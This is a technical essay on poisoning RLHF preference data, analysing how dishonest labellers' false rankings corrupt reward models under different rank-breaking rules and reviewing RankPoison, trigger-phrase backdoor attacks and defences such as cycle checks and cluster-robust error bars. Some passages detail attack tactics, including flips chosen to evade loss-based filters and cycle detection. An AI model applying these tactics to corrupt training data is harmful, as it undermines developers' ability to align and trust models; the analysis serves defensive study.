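Nectar, a dataset that GPT-4 also scored, has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each and 3.8 million pairs, according to The Decoder's *Starling-7B is a compact but capable LLM trained with AI feedback*. Seven responses form 21 pairs, and 183,000 × 21 is about 3.84 million, so the 3.8 million total appears to include every pair.

The reward model trained on Nectar probably never used those pairs separately. Zhu, Frick and colleagues report in its model card, *Starling-RM-7B-alpha*, that they trained it with a "K-wise maximum likelihood estimator". The card gives no formula, but it links the estimator to the paper by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, whose maximum likelihood estimator for whole rankings uses the Plackett–Luce model. According to *Starling-RM-34B*, a larger reward model used the same data and estimator.

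Under Plackett–Luce, each ranking of seven responses supplies six choices, or about 1.1 million in total. Moving the worst response to first place makes six of the 21 pairs false but corrupts only one choice. Moving the best response to last place also makes six pairs false, but it corrupts all six choices. The figure of 3.8 million pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much a false ranking would affect this model.

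### Five breaking rules and the same false rankings

A developer who does break rankings could keep all the pairs, only the pairs of neighbours, or only the pairs that include the top response. Keeping a single pair is also possible, with the top response against either the bottom one or a random other. The table shows how many of the kept pairs are false when the honest order is A, B, C, D:

| Submitted ranking | All pairs | Neighbours only | Best against each other response | Best against worst | Best against a random other |
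|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D (top neighbours swapped) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 | 1/3 chance |
| A, C, B, D (middle neighbours swapped) | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 1 | never |
| D, A, B, C (worst promoted) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | always |
| B, C, D, A (best buried) | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 1/3 chance |
| D, B, C, A (best and worst exchanged) | 5 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | always |
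| D, C, B, A (full reversal) | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 | always |

Keeping only the top response's pairs makes promotion more effective, because the promoted response wins every remaining pair. In a ranking of nine responses, promoting the worst to the top makes 8 of the 36 pairs false. If the developer keeps only the top response's pairs, all 8 of them are false.

Keeping only pairs of neighbours in a ranking reduces the number of false pairs, but a model can still learn the whole corrupted order from them. Suppose the honest ranking is A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and an attacker moves D to the top. The kept pairs are then D over A, A over B and B over C. Only the first is false, but a model that fits all three must also score D above B and C. The dataset also lacks the pair C over D, which the honest ranking would have supplied.

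Comparing gradients is fairer than counting false pairs. If the model scores the responses 3, 2, 1 and 0 and each ranking has a total weight of 1, promoting D shifts the gradients by a total of 0.81 with neighbours only, 1.00 with all pairs, 1.56 with best against worst, and 1.74 with best against each other response. Burying A gives the same totals, except that best against each other response gives 0.93.

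### Rules that distort honest rankings

Some of these rules give wrong scores even when nobody cheats. Khetan and Oh describe a test from earlier work by Azari Soufiani and colleagues. The test assumes that labellers follow the Plackett–Luce model. To pass, a rule that compares one place in the ranking with any lower place must compare that place with every lower place. Keeping all pairs passes, and so does comparing the best response with every other response. Keeping only pairs of neighbours fails, and so does comparing only the best response with the worst.

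Selecting pairs by where the responses finished in the ranking biases the scores, and more data doesn't correct the bias. In the example, an honest labeller prefers A to B 73 per cent of the time. A is ahead in only 69 per cent of the rankings where the two are neighbours, but in 93 per cent of those where they take first and last place. Keeping only neighbouring pairs therefore makes the scores too close together, and keeping only the first-against-last pair spreads them too far apart.

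Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected response at random, which avoids this bias because every lower-ranked response was equally likely to be picked. Always rejecting the lowest-scored response would have failed the test.

### Disjoint pairs

Statisticians sometimes keep only pairs that have no response in common. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) uses such pairs to test whether two groups of people have the same preferences. Its random disjoint method randomly splits each ranking of k responses into k/2 pairs, rounded down. A ranking of nine gives four pairs, with one response left over.

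Under the Plackett–Luce model, two pairs from the same ranking have independent outcomes if they have no response in common, so the standard theory for independent comparisons applies to them. The model is equivalent to adding separate random noise to each response's score and sorting the results, and two such pairs share no noise.

Rastogi and colleagues also give a test that works with dependent pairs. It repeatedly shuffles the rankings between the two groups and checks whether the real difference between the groups is larger than the differences after shuffling. Because it moves whole rankings rather than single pairs, it controls the false-alarm rate even if the developer uses every pair.

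Disjoint breaking reduces the number of false pairs but not their expected share. There are three ways to split A, B, C and D into two pairs, and D appears in exactly one pair each time. If an attacker moves D from last place to first, one of the two kept pairs is false, compared with three of the six possible pairs. If an attacker fully reverses a ranking of nine, every pair is false either way, but disjoint breaking keeps four pairs instead of thirty-six.

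Keeping only disjoint pairs, which have no response in common, helps when the loss is pooled, because a ranking's weight then grows roughly in proportion to its length rather than to the square of it. A ranking of nine responses supplies twice as many disjoint pairs as a ranking of four, but six times as many pairs if the developer keeps them all.

In return, the method discards a lot of information from honest rankings. With the example's scores, it needs about twice as many rankings to estimate the gap between A and D as precisely as using all pairs would. The discarded pairs depend on the kept ones, but they still contain information.

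### Partial rankings

A labeller may rank only the best few responses and leave the others unordered. If they rank the top m of k responses, each ranked response beats everything below it, which gives m(2k − m − 1)/2 pairs, as *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* shows. Ranking the top three of nine gives 21 pairs, compared with 36 for the full ranking.

Plackett–Luce can use a top-m list, which ranks only the first m items, without splitting it into pairs. Zhao, Liu and Xia (2020), in *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences*, give the probability of such a list as the product of the probabilities of its first m choices, omitting the remaining choices.

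When the labeller names only the top responses, promoting a bad response makes a larger share of the pairs false than it would in a full ranking, and burying a good response makes a smaller share false. If the labeller names only a winner, promoting D makes all three pairs false. Burying A makes only the pair that puts B above A false, because the dataset records that B won but not the order of C, D and A. If the labeller names the top two, promotion makes three of the five pairs false and burying makes two false. With a full ranking, each attack makes three of the six pairs false.

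Top-m lists pass the consistency test with equal weights, but other partial rankings may not. Suppose that honest labellers name only the worst of three responses, whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0. Each answer gives two pairs, in which the other two responses beat the one named worst. The response with a score of 2 wins 82 per cent of its recorded pairs against the response with a score of 1, although labellers prefer it only 73 per cent of the time.

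### Khetan and Oh's weights

Khetan and Oh avoid this error by using only responses that they call separators. A separator divides all the other responses into those ranked above it and those ranked below it, with at least one below. Suppose a labeller puts A first and D last but doesn't order B and C. This partial ranking implies five pairs, but A is the only separator, so the method keeps A over B, A over C and A over D, and drops B over D and C over D.

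Each pair then has a weight of 1/(k − p), where p is the place of the winning response. In a full ranking of four, the first response's three wins get a weight of 1/3 each, the second response's two wins get 1/2 each, and the third response's one win gets 1. The weights for each of these three places add up to 1, just as each place supplies one choice under Plackett–Luce.

In one simulation, each labeller saw 128 of 1,024 items, and the partial rankings had separators at eight random places. The squared error of the weighted method fell in inverse proportion to the number of rankings. A method that gave equal weight to the same number of randomly chosen pairs had an error that more data didn't remove. But Khetan and Oh note that such a biased method can be more accurate when there are few rankings, because its estimates vary less.

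The weights matter most when lists differ in length. In another simulation, 1,024 labellers named their top eight of 128 items, and 81,920 labellers made a single choice from a set whose size the researchers varied. When that set had two items, equal weights made the mean squared error roughly ten times as large. Each top-eight list gives 988 pairs, so these lists supplied about 93 per cent of all pairs. An attacker who falsified one of them would control 988 times the weight of a single two-way choice under equal weights, but eight times under Khetan and Oh's weights.

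The same weights make some corrupted lists more harmful. The table gives the false share of the weight for the two attacks on A, B, C and D:

| Responses named | D promoted, equal weights | D promoted, Khetan and Oh's weights | A buried, equal weights | A buried, Khetan and Oh's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 100% | 100% | 33% | 33% |
| Top two | 60% | 50% | 40% | 42% |
| Full ranking | 50% | 33% | 50% | 61% |

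When D moves to first place in a full ranking, its three false wins have the lowest weight, 1/3 each. When A moves to last place, B, C and D get false wins with weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 11/6 of the total weight of 3, or 61 per cent. Plackett–Luce has the same weakness to burying.

### The price of keeping fewer pairs

The cost in honest information and the damage from an attack can both be calculated for the example. As in the earlier comparison of the two losses, the true scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and an attacker replaces 1 per cent of the honest rankings with one false order. The table leaves out the two rules that fail with honest data:

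| Pairs kept | Honest rankings needed for equal precision (all pairs = 1) | Shrinkage of the A–D gap, D promoted | Shrinkage of the A–D gap, A buried |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, equal weights | 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| All, Khetan and Oh's weights | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Random disjoint | 2.1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Best against each other response | 4.3 | 0.27 | 0 |
| Best against a random other | 5.3 | 0.27 | 0 |

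Reducing each ranking to one pair, as Tunstall and colleagues did, requires about five times as many honest rankings and makes promotion more than three times as damaging. Both attacks then do about as much damage as when a developer keeps only each labeller's first choice. With all six pairs, the model also learns from D's many losses to B and C when A comes first.

Khetan and Oh's weights give the best precision in the table, but they nearly double the damage from burying A compared with equal weights. Random disjoint pairs don't reduce the damage in this example, because the expected gradient is the same as with all pairs.

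These exact figures don't carry over to UltraFeedback, which has only one set of scores per prompt. But an attacker who wants to promote a particular kind of response would still benefit from a rule that keeps only the winner's pairs, because the false winner never appears as a loser.

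## Attacks that flip pairs one at a time

Most published attacks on preference data flip separate pairs, and the papers report the share flipped. Those shares are hard to apply to rankings because a dishonest labeller who submits a ranking can't choose each pair's direction independently. Figures below without a named source follow from the definitions.

### RankPoison

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, an attack that makes a language model give longer answers. Longer answers cost more because providers commonly charge by the token (a word or part of a word). RankPoison swaps the preferred and rejected responses in separate pairs and, despite its name, does not reorder rankings. It chooses pairs whose reversal favours longer responses and should do little harm to safety training.

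Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 preferences, using its labels for which response is less harmful. They started from the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B, and then used the reward model to train LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning. RankPoison flipped 5 per cent of the pairs. A simpler attack flipped the same share, picked at random from the pairs in which the shorter response had won.

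| Measure | Clean labels | Random flips | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 41.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% |
| Reward model scores the safer response higher | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Average answer length in tokens | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

RankPoison made the answers 36 per cent longer on average, but it lowered the reward model's safety accuracy by only one percentage point. A developer who tested only that accuracy would probably miss the attack. The share of harmful answers rose by a third, though safety suffered less than under random flips.

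With 1 per cent of pairs flipped, neither attack made most answers longer. RankPoison did so at 3 per cent, the next rate tested. It also worked on a 13-billion-parameter model and on the HH-RLHF dataset, where it raised the average answer length from 42 to 55 tokens, while random flips had almost no effect.

The pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF may have come from rankings. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related dataset in which workers ranked several responses to each prompt, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Its smaller release has 30,207 labelled responses and 30,144 pairs for each criterion. These nearly equal counts are consistent with rankings of three responses, since three responses form three pairs. However, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), whose training framework and data Wang and colleagues used, describes workers comparing two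 responses at a time. In either case, RankPoison treats every pair as separate.

### Later studies that count in pairs

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to achieve the same effect with fewer flips. They first ran RankPoison at 5 per cent on two datasets and trained three language models with DPO. Answers became 25 to 44 per cent longer with PKU-SafeRLHF and 55 to 163 per cent longer with HH-RLHF. They then calculated a smaller set of flips meant to produce the same reward model, with 8 to 13 per cent fewer flips on PKU-SafeRLHF and 20 to 30 per cent fewer on HH-RLHF. Answers were still longer than normal, but the increase on HH-RLHF was smaller than with the original flips.

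Much lower rates can work if the attacker also edits the prompts. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) flipped pairs from HH-RLHF and added a trigger phrase to their prompts, so that the trained model would give harmful answers when the phrase appeared. Flipping 0.5 per cent of the pairs, about 212, was enough when they used a model trained on clean data to help choose the pairs. After five passes through the data, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers at 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.3 when the pairs were chosen at random. Without a trigger, the attack needed far more flipped pairs. Flipping a selected 25 per cent had about the same effect as flipping a random 50 per cent. A labeller who can only report preferences can't add a trigger, so the higher rates are the relevant ones here.

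Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, studied a dishonest training platform that flips pairs on a chosen topic after a user uploads them. In their test, a quarter of the pairs contained hate speech, and the platform flipped between 25 and 100 per cent of the hate-speech pairs. Flipping all of them lowered the reward model's accuracy from 65.7 to 59.1 per cent with DistilBERT and from 66.7 to 63.4 per cent with GPT-2, both small language models.

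Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, flipped pairs at random to test training methods designed for unreliable labels. Their own method, PLC-DPO, estimates during training whether each label is correct, reversed or nearly a tie, and adjusts the loss accordingly. They compared each trained model's answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on clean data. As the flipped share rose from 5 to 30 per cent, the win rate of rDPO, an existing robust method, fell from 49 to 27 per cent, while PLC-DPO's fell only from 67 to 62 per cent. The test had 80 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of roughly 5 percentage points.

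| Study | Pairs in the data | Share flipped | Where the pairs came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, main test | About 330,000 | 1–20% | Possibly rankings |
| Kusaka and colleagues | 73,907 and 160,800 | Up to 5% | Possibly rankings; separate choices |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | 42,537 | 0.1–5% with a trigger, up to 50% without | Separate choices |
| Entezami and Naseh | 6,192 | About 6–25% | Separate choices |
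| Cho and colleagues | One per prompt | 5–30% | Scores for four responses |

The separate choices all come from HH-RLHF. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers chose between two responses at each step of a conversation. Each choice is a ranking of two, so one false ranking in this dataset produces only one false pair.

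None of the five studies takes longer rankings into account. Entezami and Naseh mention that a ranking of N responses yields N(N−1)/2 pairs, but their attack flips pairs one at a time. Cho and colleagues used the reduced UltraFeedback dataset, which keeps only the top response and a random other one. Flipping such a pair always makes the best response the rejected one. A false ranking that puts D first would make A, the best response, the rejected one only when A is picked as the random other response, which happens one time in three.

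### Why a share of pairs does not carry over to rankings

An attacker who tampers after rank-breaking, such as the platform Entezami and Naseh describe, can flip any pair without changing the others. In *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2022) similarly assume that an attacker on rank aggregation can insert, delete or flip single comparisons. By contrast, a dishonest labeller has to submit a valid order, so reversing two responses that are d places apart flips at least d pairs.

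This restriction can only raise the minimum number of flipped pairs an attack needs. Kusaka and colleagues let every label change independently, and Yang and colleagues let the attacker flip any subset of the comparisons. Their lower limits therefore still hold for an attacker who submits rankings, though that attacker may need many more flips.

The extra flips can also help the attacker. Suppose an attacker wants to promote long responses, as in RankPoison, and D is longer than A but ranked below it. Any response between them can move above A if it is longer than A, and below D if it isn't. The attacker can therefore always put D above A in a way that makes every flipped pair favour the longer response. The false ranking would flip more pairs than the attacker needed, but all of them could push the reward model in the intended direction.

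The same number of flips can still have a different effect depending on whether they fall within one ranking or are spread over the whole dataset. Flips within one ranking partly cancel in the gradient, and their weight depends on whether the developer pools or averages the loss. They also affect fewer prompts, which may make it harder for the model to learn a general preference from them.

A labeller also has less choice than RankPoison's attacker about which data to corrupt, because they can corrupt only the rankings for prompts they receive. Wang and colleagues present RankPoison as something a dishonest labeller could do, but they assume that the attacker can see the entire dataset and pick the best pairs from it, which they acknowledge as a limitation. RankPoison's success at 3 per cent of pairs therefore doesn't mean that corrupting 3 per cent of rankings would be sufficient or necessary.

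### The cycles that a single flip leaves

Tampering after rank-breaking can leave evidence that a false ranking doesn't. Suppose a developer breaks the honest ranking A, B, C, D into six pairs, and an intruder then flips only A against D. The data now contains two three-way cycles:

- A beats B, B beats D, and D beats A.
- A beats C, C beats D, and D beats A.

Flipping one pair of responses ranked d places apart creates d−1 three-response cycles, one for each response ranked between them. Responses outside that range create none, because they still beat both members of the pair or lose to both.

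A developer needs to check only groups of three. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains that if every pair has a winner, any longer cycle contains a three-way one, so the pairs form a valid order exactly when there are no three-way cycles. The number of such cycles follows from each response's wins, w:

three-way cycles = k(k−1)(k−2)/6 − sum over responses of w(w−1)/2

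The first term counts all groups of three, and the second counts the groups without a cycle, since each of these has one response that beats the other two. After the A–D flip, A and B have two wins each and C and D have one each, so the formula gives 4 − 2 = 2.

The cycles can also show which pair is false. A–D appears in both cycles, and no other pair does, so reversing it is the only single change that restores a valid order. If the intruder flips a pair two places apart, there is only one cycle, and reversing any of its three pairs would remove it. Flipping two neighbours leaves no cycle at all. The table counts the possible single flips by what they leave behind:

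| Responses (k) | No cycle | One cycle | Two or more cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 4 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| 9 | 8 of 36 | 7 of 36 | 21 of 36 |

A cycle check would therefore catch 78 per cent of random single flips in rankings of nine, but only half in rankings of four. An intruder who knows about the check can avoid it by flipping enough pairs to form a valid order. A developer who still has the original rankings can run a better check by splitting them into pairs again and comparing these with the training pairs. This reveals every flip made after the first split, including those between neighbours.

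### When cycle checks fail or mislead

The check works only if the data includes all three pairs from some groups of three responses. If the developer keeps one pair per prompt, only neighbouring pairs, or only the top response's pairs, no three-way cycle can occur. The developer also has to know which pairs came from the same ranking. Combining several honest labellers' rankings by majority vote can also produce cycles (the Condorcet paradox).

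When labellers judge each pair separately, cycles often occur without any attack. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, had language models compare every pair in groups of four responses. Between 5 and 9 per cent of the groups contained a cycle. The rate was 5.0 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 8.2 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2. Cycles can also arise when different pairs are judged by different criteria. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds such cycles from UltraFeedback's ratings, so one response might beat a second on honesty but lose to a third on helpfulness.

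Most cycles in practice seem to be noise. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports experiments in which removing them improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning. A cycle among separately judged pairs is therefore weak evidence of an attack. But if all the pairs come from one strict ranking, an honest labeller can't have produced a cycle, so even one means that someone changed the data or that the software made an error.

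Liu and colleagues also argue that pairs involved in more cycles are more likely to be wrong, and their method removes such pairs before training. They note that a consistent bias, such as always preferring longer answers, differs from random error. An attacker who sorts every set of responses by length creates no cycles, so removing cycles would not remove this corruption.

### Looking for a consistent false ranking

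A developer can check a labeller by asking other people to label the same responses. In the larger BeaverTails dataset, each response received an average of 3.34 annotations from different workers, but the workers agreed on only 60.9 per cent of harmlessness preferences and 62.4 per cent of helpfulness preferences. With so much disagreement, one conflicting answer is weak evidence that a labeller is dishonest.

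Repeat labelling works better against someone who cheats consistently. If honest workers agree on 60.9 per cent of pairs, a worker who reverses every harmlessness judgement would agree with them on 39.1 per cent. Telling these two rates apart with a 5 per cent chance of error in each direction takes about 55 independent pairs. It would take more if the pairs came from the same few rankings, and many more if the worker reversed only some judgements.

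A trained model's scores can also help identify flipped pairs. When Cho and colleagues flipped 20 per cent of the pairs, their method detected the reversed labels with an AUROC of 0.731, meaning that it rated a random flipped pair as more likely to be flipped than a random unflipped one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

To counter RankPoison, Wang and colleagues tested a simpler filter that removes the 5 per cent of pairs with the highest training loss. The share of answers longer than the clean model's fell from 73.1 to 65.3 per cent, so most of the attack's effect remained. The share of harmful answers rose from 9.9 to 12.0 per cent. RankPoison avoids flips that would greatly change a clean model's loss, so high loss is a poor way to find the pairs it does flip.

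Developers can also keep a pair only if several models agree with its label. The data pipeline in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) requires agreement from a trusted reward model and from either a second reward model or a group of language-model judges. A false label must then match more than one model's preference to stay in the data, but the rule also discards correct labels when the trusted model is wrong.

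If the dataset contains rankings, the developer can compare each whole ranking with a model's scores. If the scores are roughly correct, a large reordering conflicts with them on many pairs, so it should be easier to find than a single flipped pair. A swap of close neighbours can still look like honest disagreement.

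## One dishonest labeller, counted in four units

The same attack by a dishonest labeller can look large or small depending on whether we measure it in labellers, rankings, flipped pairs or loss weight. Figures below without a named source follow from the definitions.

### One labeller's share of InstructGPT's data

About 40 labellers ranked responses to the 33,207 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model. If each prompt has one ranking and the labellers split the work equally, one labeller supplied about 830 rankings. Those rankings contain 4,980 pairs if every list has four responses and 29,880 if every list has nine.

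The equal share is an assumption, because Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many rankings each person made. Contractors also wrote example answers and evaluated the finished models, so some may have ranked far more than others. A labeller who did a tenth of the ranking would control about 3,300 rankings.

Suppose every list has nine responses and the dishonest labeller always moves the worst one to the top. The developer keeps all pairs and uses the averaged loss, which gives each ranking a weight of 1.

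| Unit | Corrupted | Total | Share | Most useful for judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 1 | 40 | 2.5% | The access an attacker needs |
| Rankings | 830 | 33,207 | 2.5% | The effort an attacker spends |
| Pairs | 6,640 | 1,195,452 | 0.56% | How the attack compares with pairwise studies |
| Loss weight | 184 | 33,207 | 0.56% | The effect on training |

Counting labellers shows how many people an attacker has to recruit or get hired. This count doesn't apply to an intruder who edits the finished file, because they aren't limited to one labeller's share.

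The number of corrupted rankings measures the labeller's effort, because the labeller makes one false submission per prompt whether it flips one pair or thirty-six. Corrupted pairs are the unit to use when comparing the attack with RankPoison and similar work.

Of the four units, loss weight best indicates the effect on training, because it determines how strongly the false pairs influence the scores. It is still only a rough guide, since flips within a ranking partly cancel, and it depends on the loss function. Under Plackett–Luce, this attack corrupts 0.31 per cent of all choices in the dataset, while moving the best response to the bottom each time would corrupt 2.5 per cent.

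The labeller's influence is also spread throughout training. With 64 prompts per batch, about four in five batches would contain at least one of the 830 rankings.

### Converting rankings into pairs

If every ranking has the same length, the conversion is simple. Let N be the number of rankings, M the number of corrupted ones, and f the average fraction of pairs flipped in the corrupted ones. The dataset has N × k(k−1)/2 pairs, of which M × f × k(k−1)/2 are false. The number of pairs per ranking cancels, which leaves:

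share of flipped pairs = share of corrupted rankings × f

Since f can't be more than 1, the share of flipped pairs can't exceed the share of corrupted rankings. There can be many times more flipped pairs than corrupted rankings, but each honest ranking produces as many pairs as a corrupted one.

The formula also shows how many dishonest labellers it would take to flip 5 per cent of all pairs, the rate in RankPoison's main test:

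| Change made to every ranking | Pairs flipped by 1 labeller in 40, lists of four | Labellers needed for 5%, lists of four | Pairs flipped by 1 labeller in 40, lists of nine | Labellers needed for 5%, lists of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours swapped | 0.42% | 12 | 0.07% | Impossible |
| Worst moved to top | 1.25% | 4 | 0.56% | 9 |
| Random order, on average | 1.25% | 4 | 1.25% | 4 |
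| Full reversal | 2.5% | 2 | 2.5% | 2 |

In rankings of nine items, swapping two neighbours in each ranking flips only 2.8 per cent of the pairs, so even forty dishonest labellers doing this would flip less than 5 per cent. Corrupting 1 per cent of pairs could therefore mean reversing 1 per cent of the rankings or swapping two neighbours in 36 per cent of them.

### When the lists differ in length

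The share of false pairs can exceed the share of corrupted rankings when a dataset mixes lists of different lengths. Suppose an attacker reverses 332 rankings of nine responses each, and the other 32,875 rankings are honest and have four responses each. The attacker has corrupted 1 per cent of the rankings. The reversed rankings produce 332 × 36 = 11,952 pairs, all false, and the honest ones produce 32,875 × 6 = 197,250, so 5.7 per cent of all pairs are false.

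The general formula, for any mix of lengths, is:

share of flipped pairs = share of corrupted rankings × (average flipped pairs per corrupted ranking / average pairs per ranking in the whole dataset)

In the example, the pair share is 1% × 36/6.3, or about 5.7%. When lists have four to nine responses, as in InstructGPT's data, each list yields between 6 and 36 pairs, so the pair share is at most six times the ranking share.

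The developer's choice of weights determines how much of this reaches the loss:

| Weighting | False share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| Every pair equal (pooled) | 5.7% |
| Every Plackett–Luce choice equal | 2.6% |
| Each pair weighted by 1/(k−1) | 2.2% |
| Every ranking equal (averaged) | 1.0% |

Averaging by ranking returns the false share to the original 1 per cent. If the 332 reversed rankings instead have four items each and the honest ones have nine, pooling shrinks the false share to 0.17 per cent.

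A labeller probably can't choose how long the lists are, but can choose which ones to rank dishonestly. Suppose that half of everyone's lists have four responses and half have nine, and that one labeller in 40 reverses only the long ones. This corrupts 1.25 per cent of the rankings but 2.1 per cent of the pooled pairs.

### Why thirty-six pairs are not thirty-six observations

The pairs from one ranking depend on one another, so statisticians would call them clustered data, meaning that observations are related within a group but independent across groups.

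The usual correction is the design effect, which *Unified and Simple Sample Size Calculations for Individual or Cluster Randomized Trials* (2025) credits to the statistician Leslie Kish. It is the ratio of an estimate's true variance to the variance it would have if all the observations were independent. For groups of m observations with an average correlation of ρ between them, it is:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

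If ρ is 0, every observation counts in full. If ρ is 1, the whole group is worth a single observation.

For rankings, the design effect depends on what one is estimating. Three cases have exact answers:

| Quantity estimated | Design effect | Lists of four | Lists of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a fixed order, when the responses are equally good | (2k + 5)/9 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Differences between fitted scores, when the responses are equally good | (k + 1)/3 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
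| Share of flipped pairs, when each ranking is either honest or fully reversed | k(k−1)/2 | 6 | 36 |

The first two rows describe honest labellers who order equally good responses at random. Thirty-six pairs from one ranking provide about as much information about agreement as fourteen independent pairs.

The second row applies to scores fitted with the all-pairs loss. Han and Xu showed that these scores still converge to the true ones even though the pairs are dependent, but error bars calculated as if the pairs were independent will be too narrow. For lists of nine equally good responses, the correct error bars are √3.3 (about 1.8) times as wide.

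Deliberate corruption makes the problem worse because one decision can flip every pair in a ranking. Suppose that 2.5 per cent of rankings are fully reversed, and that a developer estimates the rate by auditing 100 rankings of nine. Treating the 3,600 pairs as independent gives a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. Because all the pairs in a reversed ranking flip together, the correct standard error is 1.6 points, six times as large, and the audit could find no false pairs.

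### Labellers are clusters too

Rankings by the same labeller can also be correlated, because they reflect that person's tastes and habits. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide for economists, warns that ignoring clusters does the most harm when they are large, even if the correlations within them are very small.

Each InstructGPT labeller would form a very large cluster of about 8,300 pairs, at ten pairs per prompt. If the average correlation between two pairs from the same labeller were only 0.01, a figure chosen for illustration, the design effect would be 84. The whole dataset of about 332,000 pairs would then estimate an average across labellers about as precisely as 4,000 independent pairs.

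*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how much such corrections can matter in evaluations of language models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was 0.44 points with the questions treated as independent and 1.34 points with them grouped by passage. On RACE-H, another reading test, grouping raised the standard error by only 10 per cent. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions. For preference data, this would mean reporting the numbers of rankings and labellers beside the number of pairs.

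One way to calculate the error bars is to resample whole groups many times and measure how much the estimate varies, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Resampling rankings accounts for the dependence within each list, but only resampling labellers also accounts for each person's habits.

Forty labellers may be barely enough for this. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) mentions a suggestion that 42 groups are enough for reliable results, and notes that the effective number of groups falls when they differ in size. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) finds that standard confidence intervals can fail on small sets of clustered questions.

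The shuffling test by Rastogi and colleagues has the same issue because it assumes that whole rankings are independent. If one labeller supplied 830 rankings, a developer should shuffle labellers instead of rankings.

### Guarantees that count single labels

Several recent papers prove that a training method tolerates limited corruption, and most state the limit in labels. For example, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) defends against a fixed budget of flipped preferences, and *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) assumes an attacker can corrupt a fixed fraction of the dataset.

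To use such a guarantee, a developer has to count the threat in flipped pairs. A labeller who reverses 830 rankings of nine responses flips 29,880 pairs, while one who only moves the worst response to the top of each ranking flips 6,640. A budget of 830 flips, one per false ranking, would be far too small for either.

Grouped flips don't by themselves invalidate these guarantees. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026), the adversary sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and only the total number of flips is limited. The guarantee therefore covers any pattern of flips within that limit, including whole reversed rankings.

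The paper assumes that the randomness in each honest label is independent, but honest pairs from the same ranking don't satisfy this. A developer could keep only pairs that have no responses in common, which do satisfy it under the Plackett–Luce model. The alternative is a theorem that treats each ranking as one data point and states the corruption limit in rankings.

### Guarantees that count whole groups

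If the developer knows which labeller supplied each ranking, much stronger guarantees are possible. In *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) study a learner that receives equally large datasets from several sources, where an adversary can replace all the data from fewer than half of them. They prove that, for a broad class of models, the learner can still get arbitrarily close to the best model if each source supplies enough data.

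This isn't possible when the adversary can pick individual examples from one dataset. Konstantinov and colleagues cite an earlier result that, if an adversary controls a share α of the examples in a two-category classification task, no method can reliably achieve an error rate below 2α, however much data it has. With 2.5 per cent of the examples corrupted, that limit is 5 per cent. The adversary in this result can change the examples as well as their labels, so the limit may be lower for someone who can only reorder responses.

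Their bound on the remaining error has two parts. The first shrinks as the honest sources supply more data in total. The second is 6α times the statistical error from a single source's data, where α is now the corrupted share of sources. With one dishonest labeller in 40, the second part is 0.15 times that single-source error.

They also prove that running a robust method on the merged data from all the sources can't give the same guarantee. A developer who deletes the labellers' identities before training therefore gives up this protection. Hiring more labellers doesn't replace it either. If each source supplies only a fixed amount of data, an adversary who controls a fixed share of the sources can always prevent the learner from reaching the best model.

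Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, work out how much it helps to know which samples came from the same source in a simpler task, estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs. If a share ε of the sources is malicious and each source supplies m samples, the smallest achievable error is of order ε/√m, even with unlimited sources. With one sample per source, it is of order ε. For m = 830, √m is about 29, so grouping would make the smallest achievable error roughly 29 times smaller, ignoring constants.

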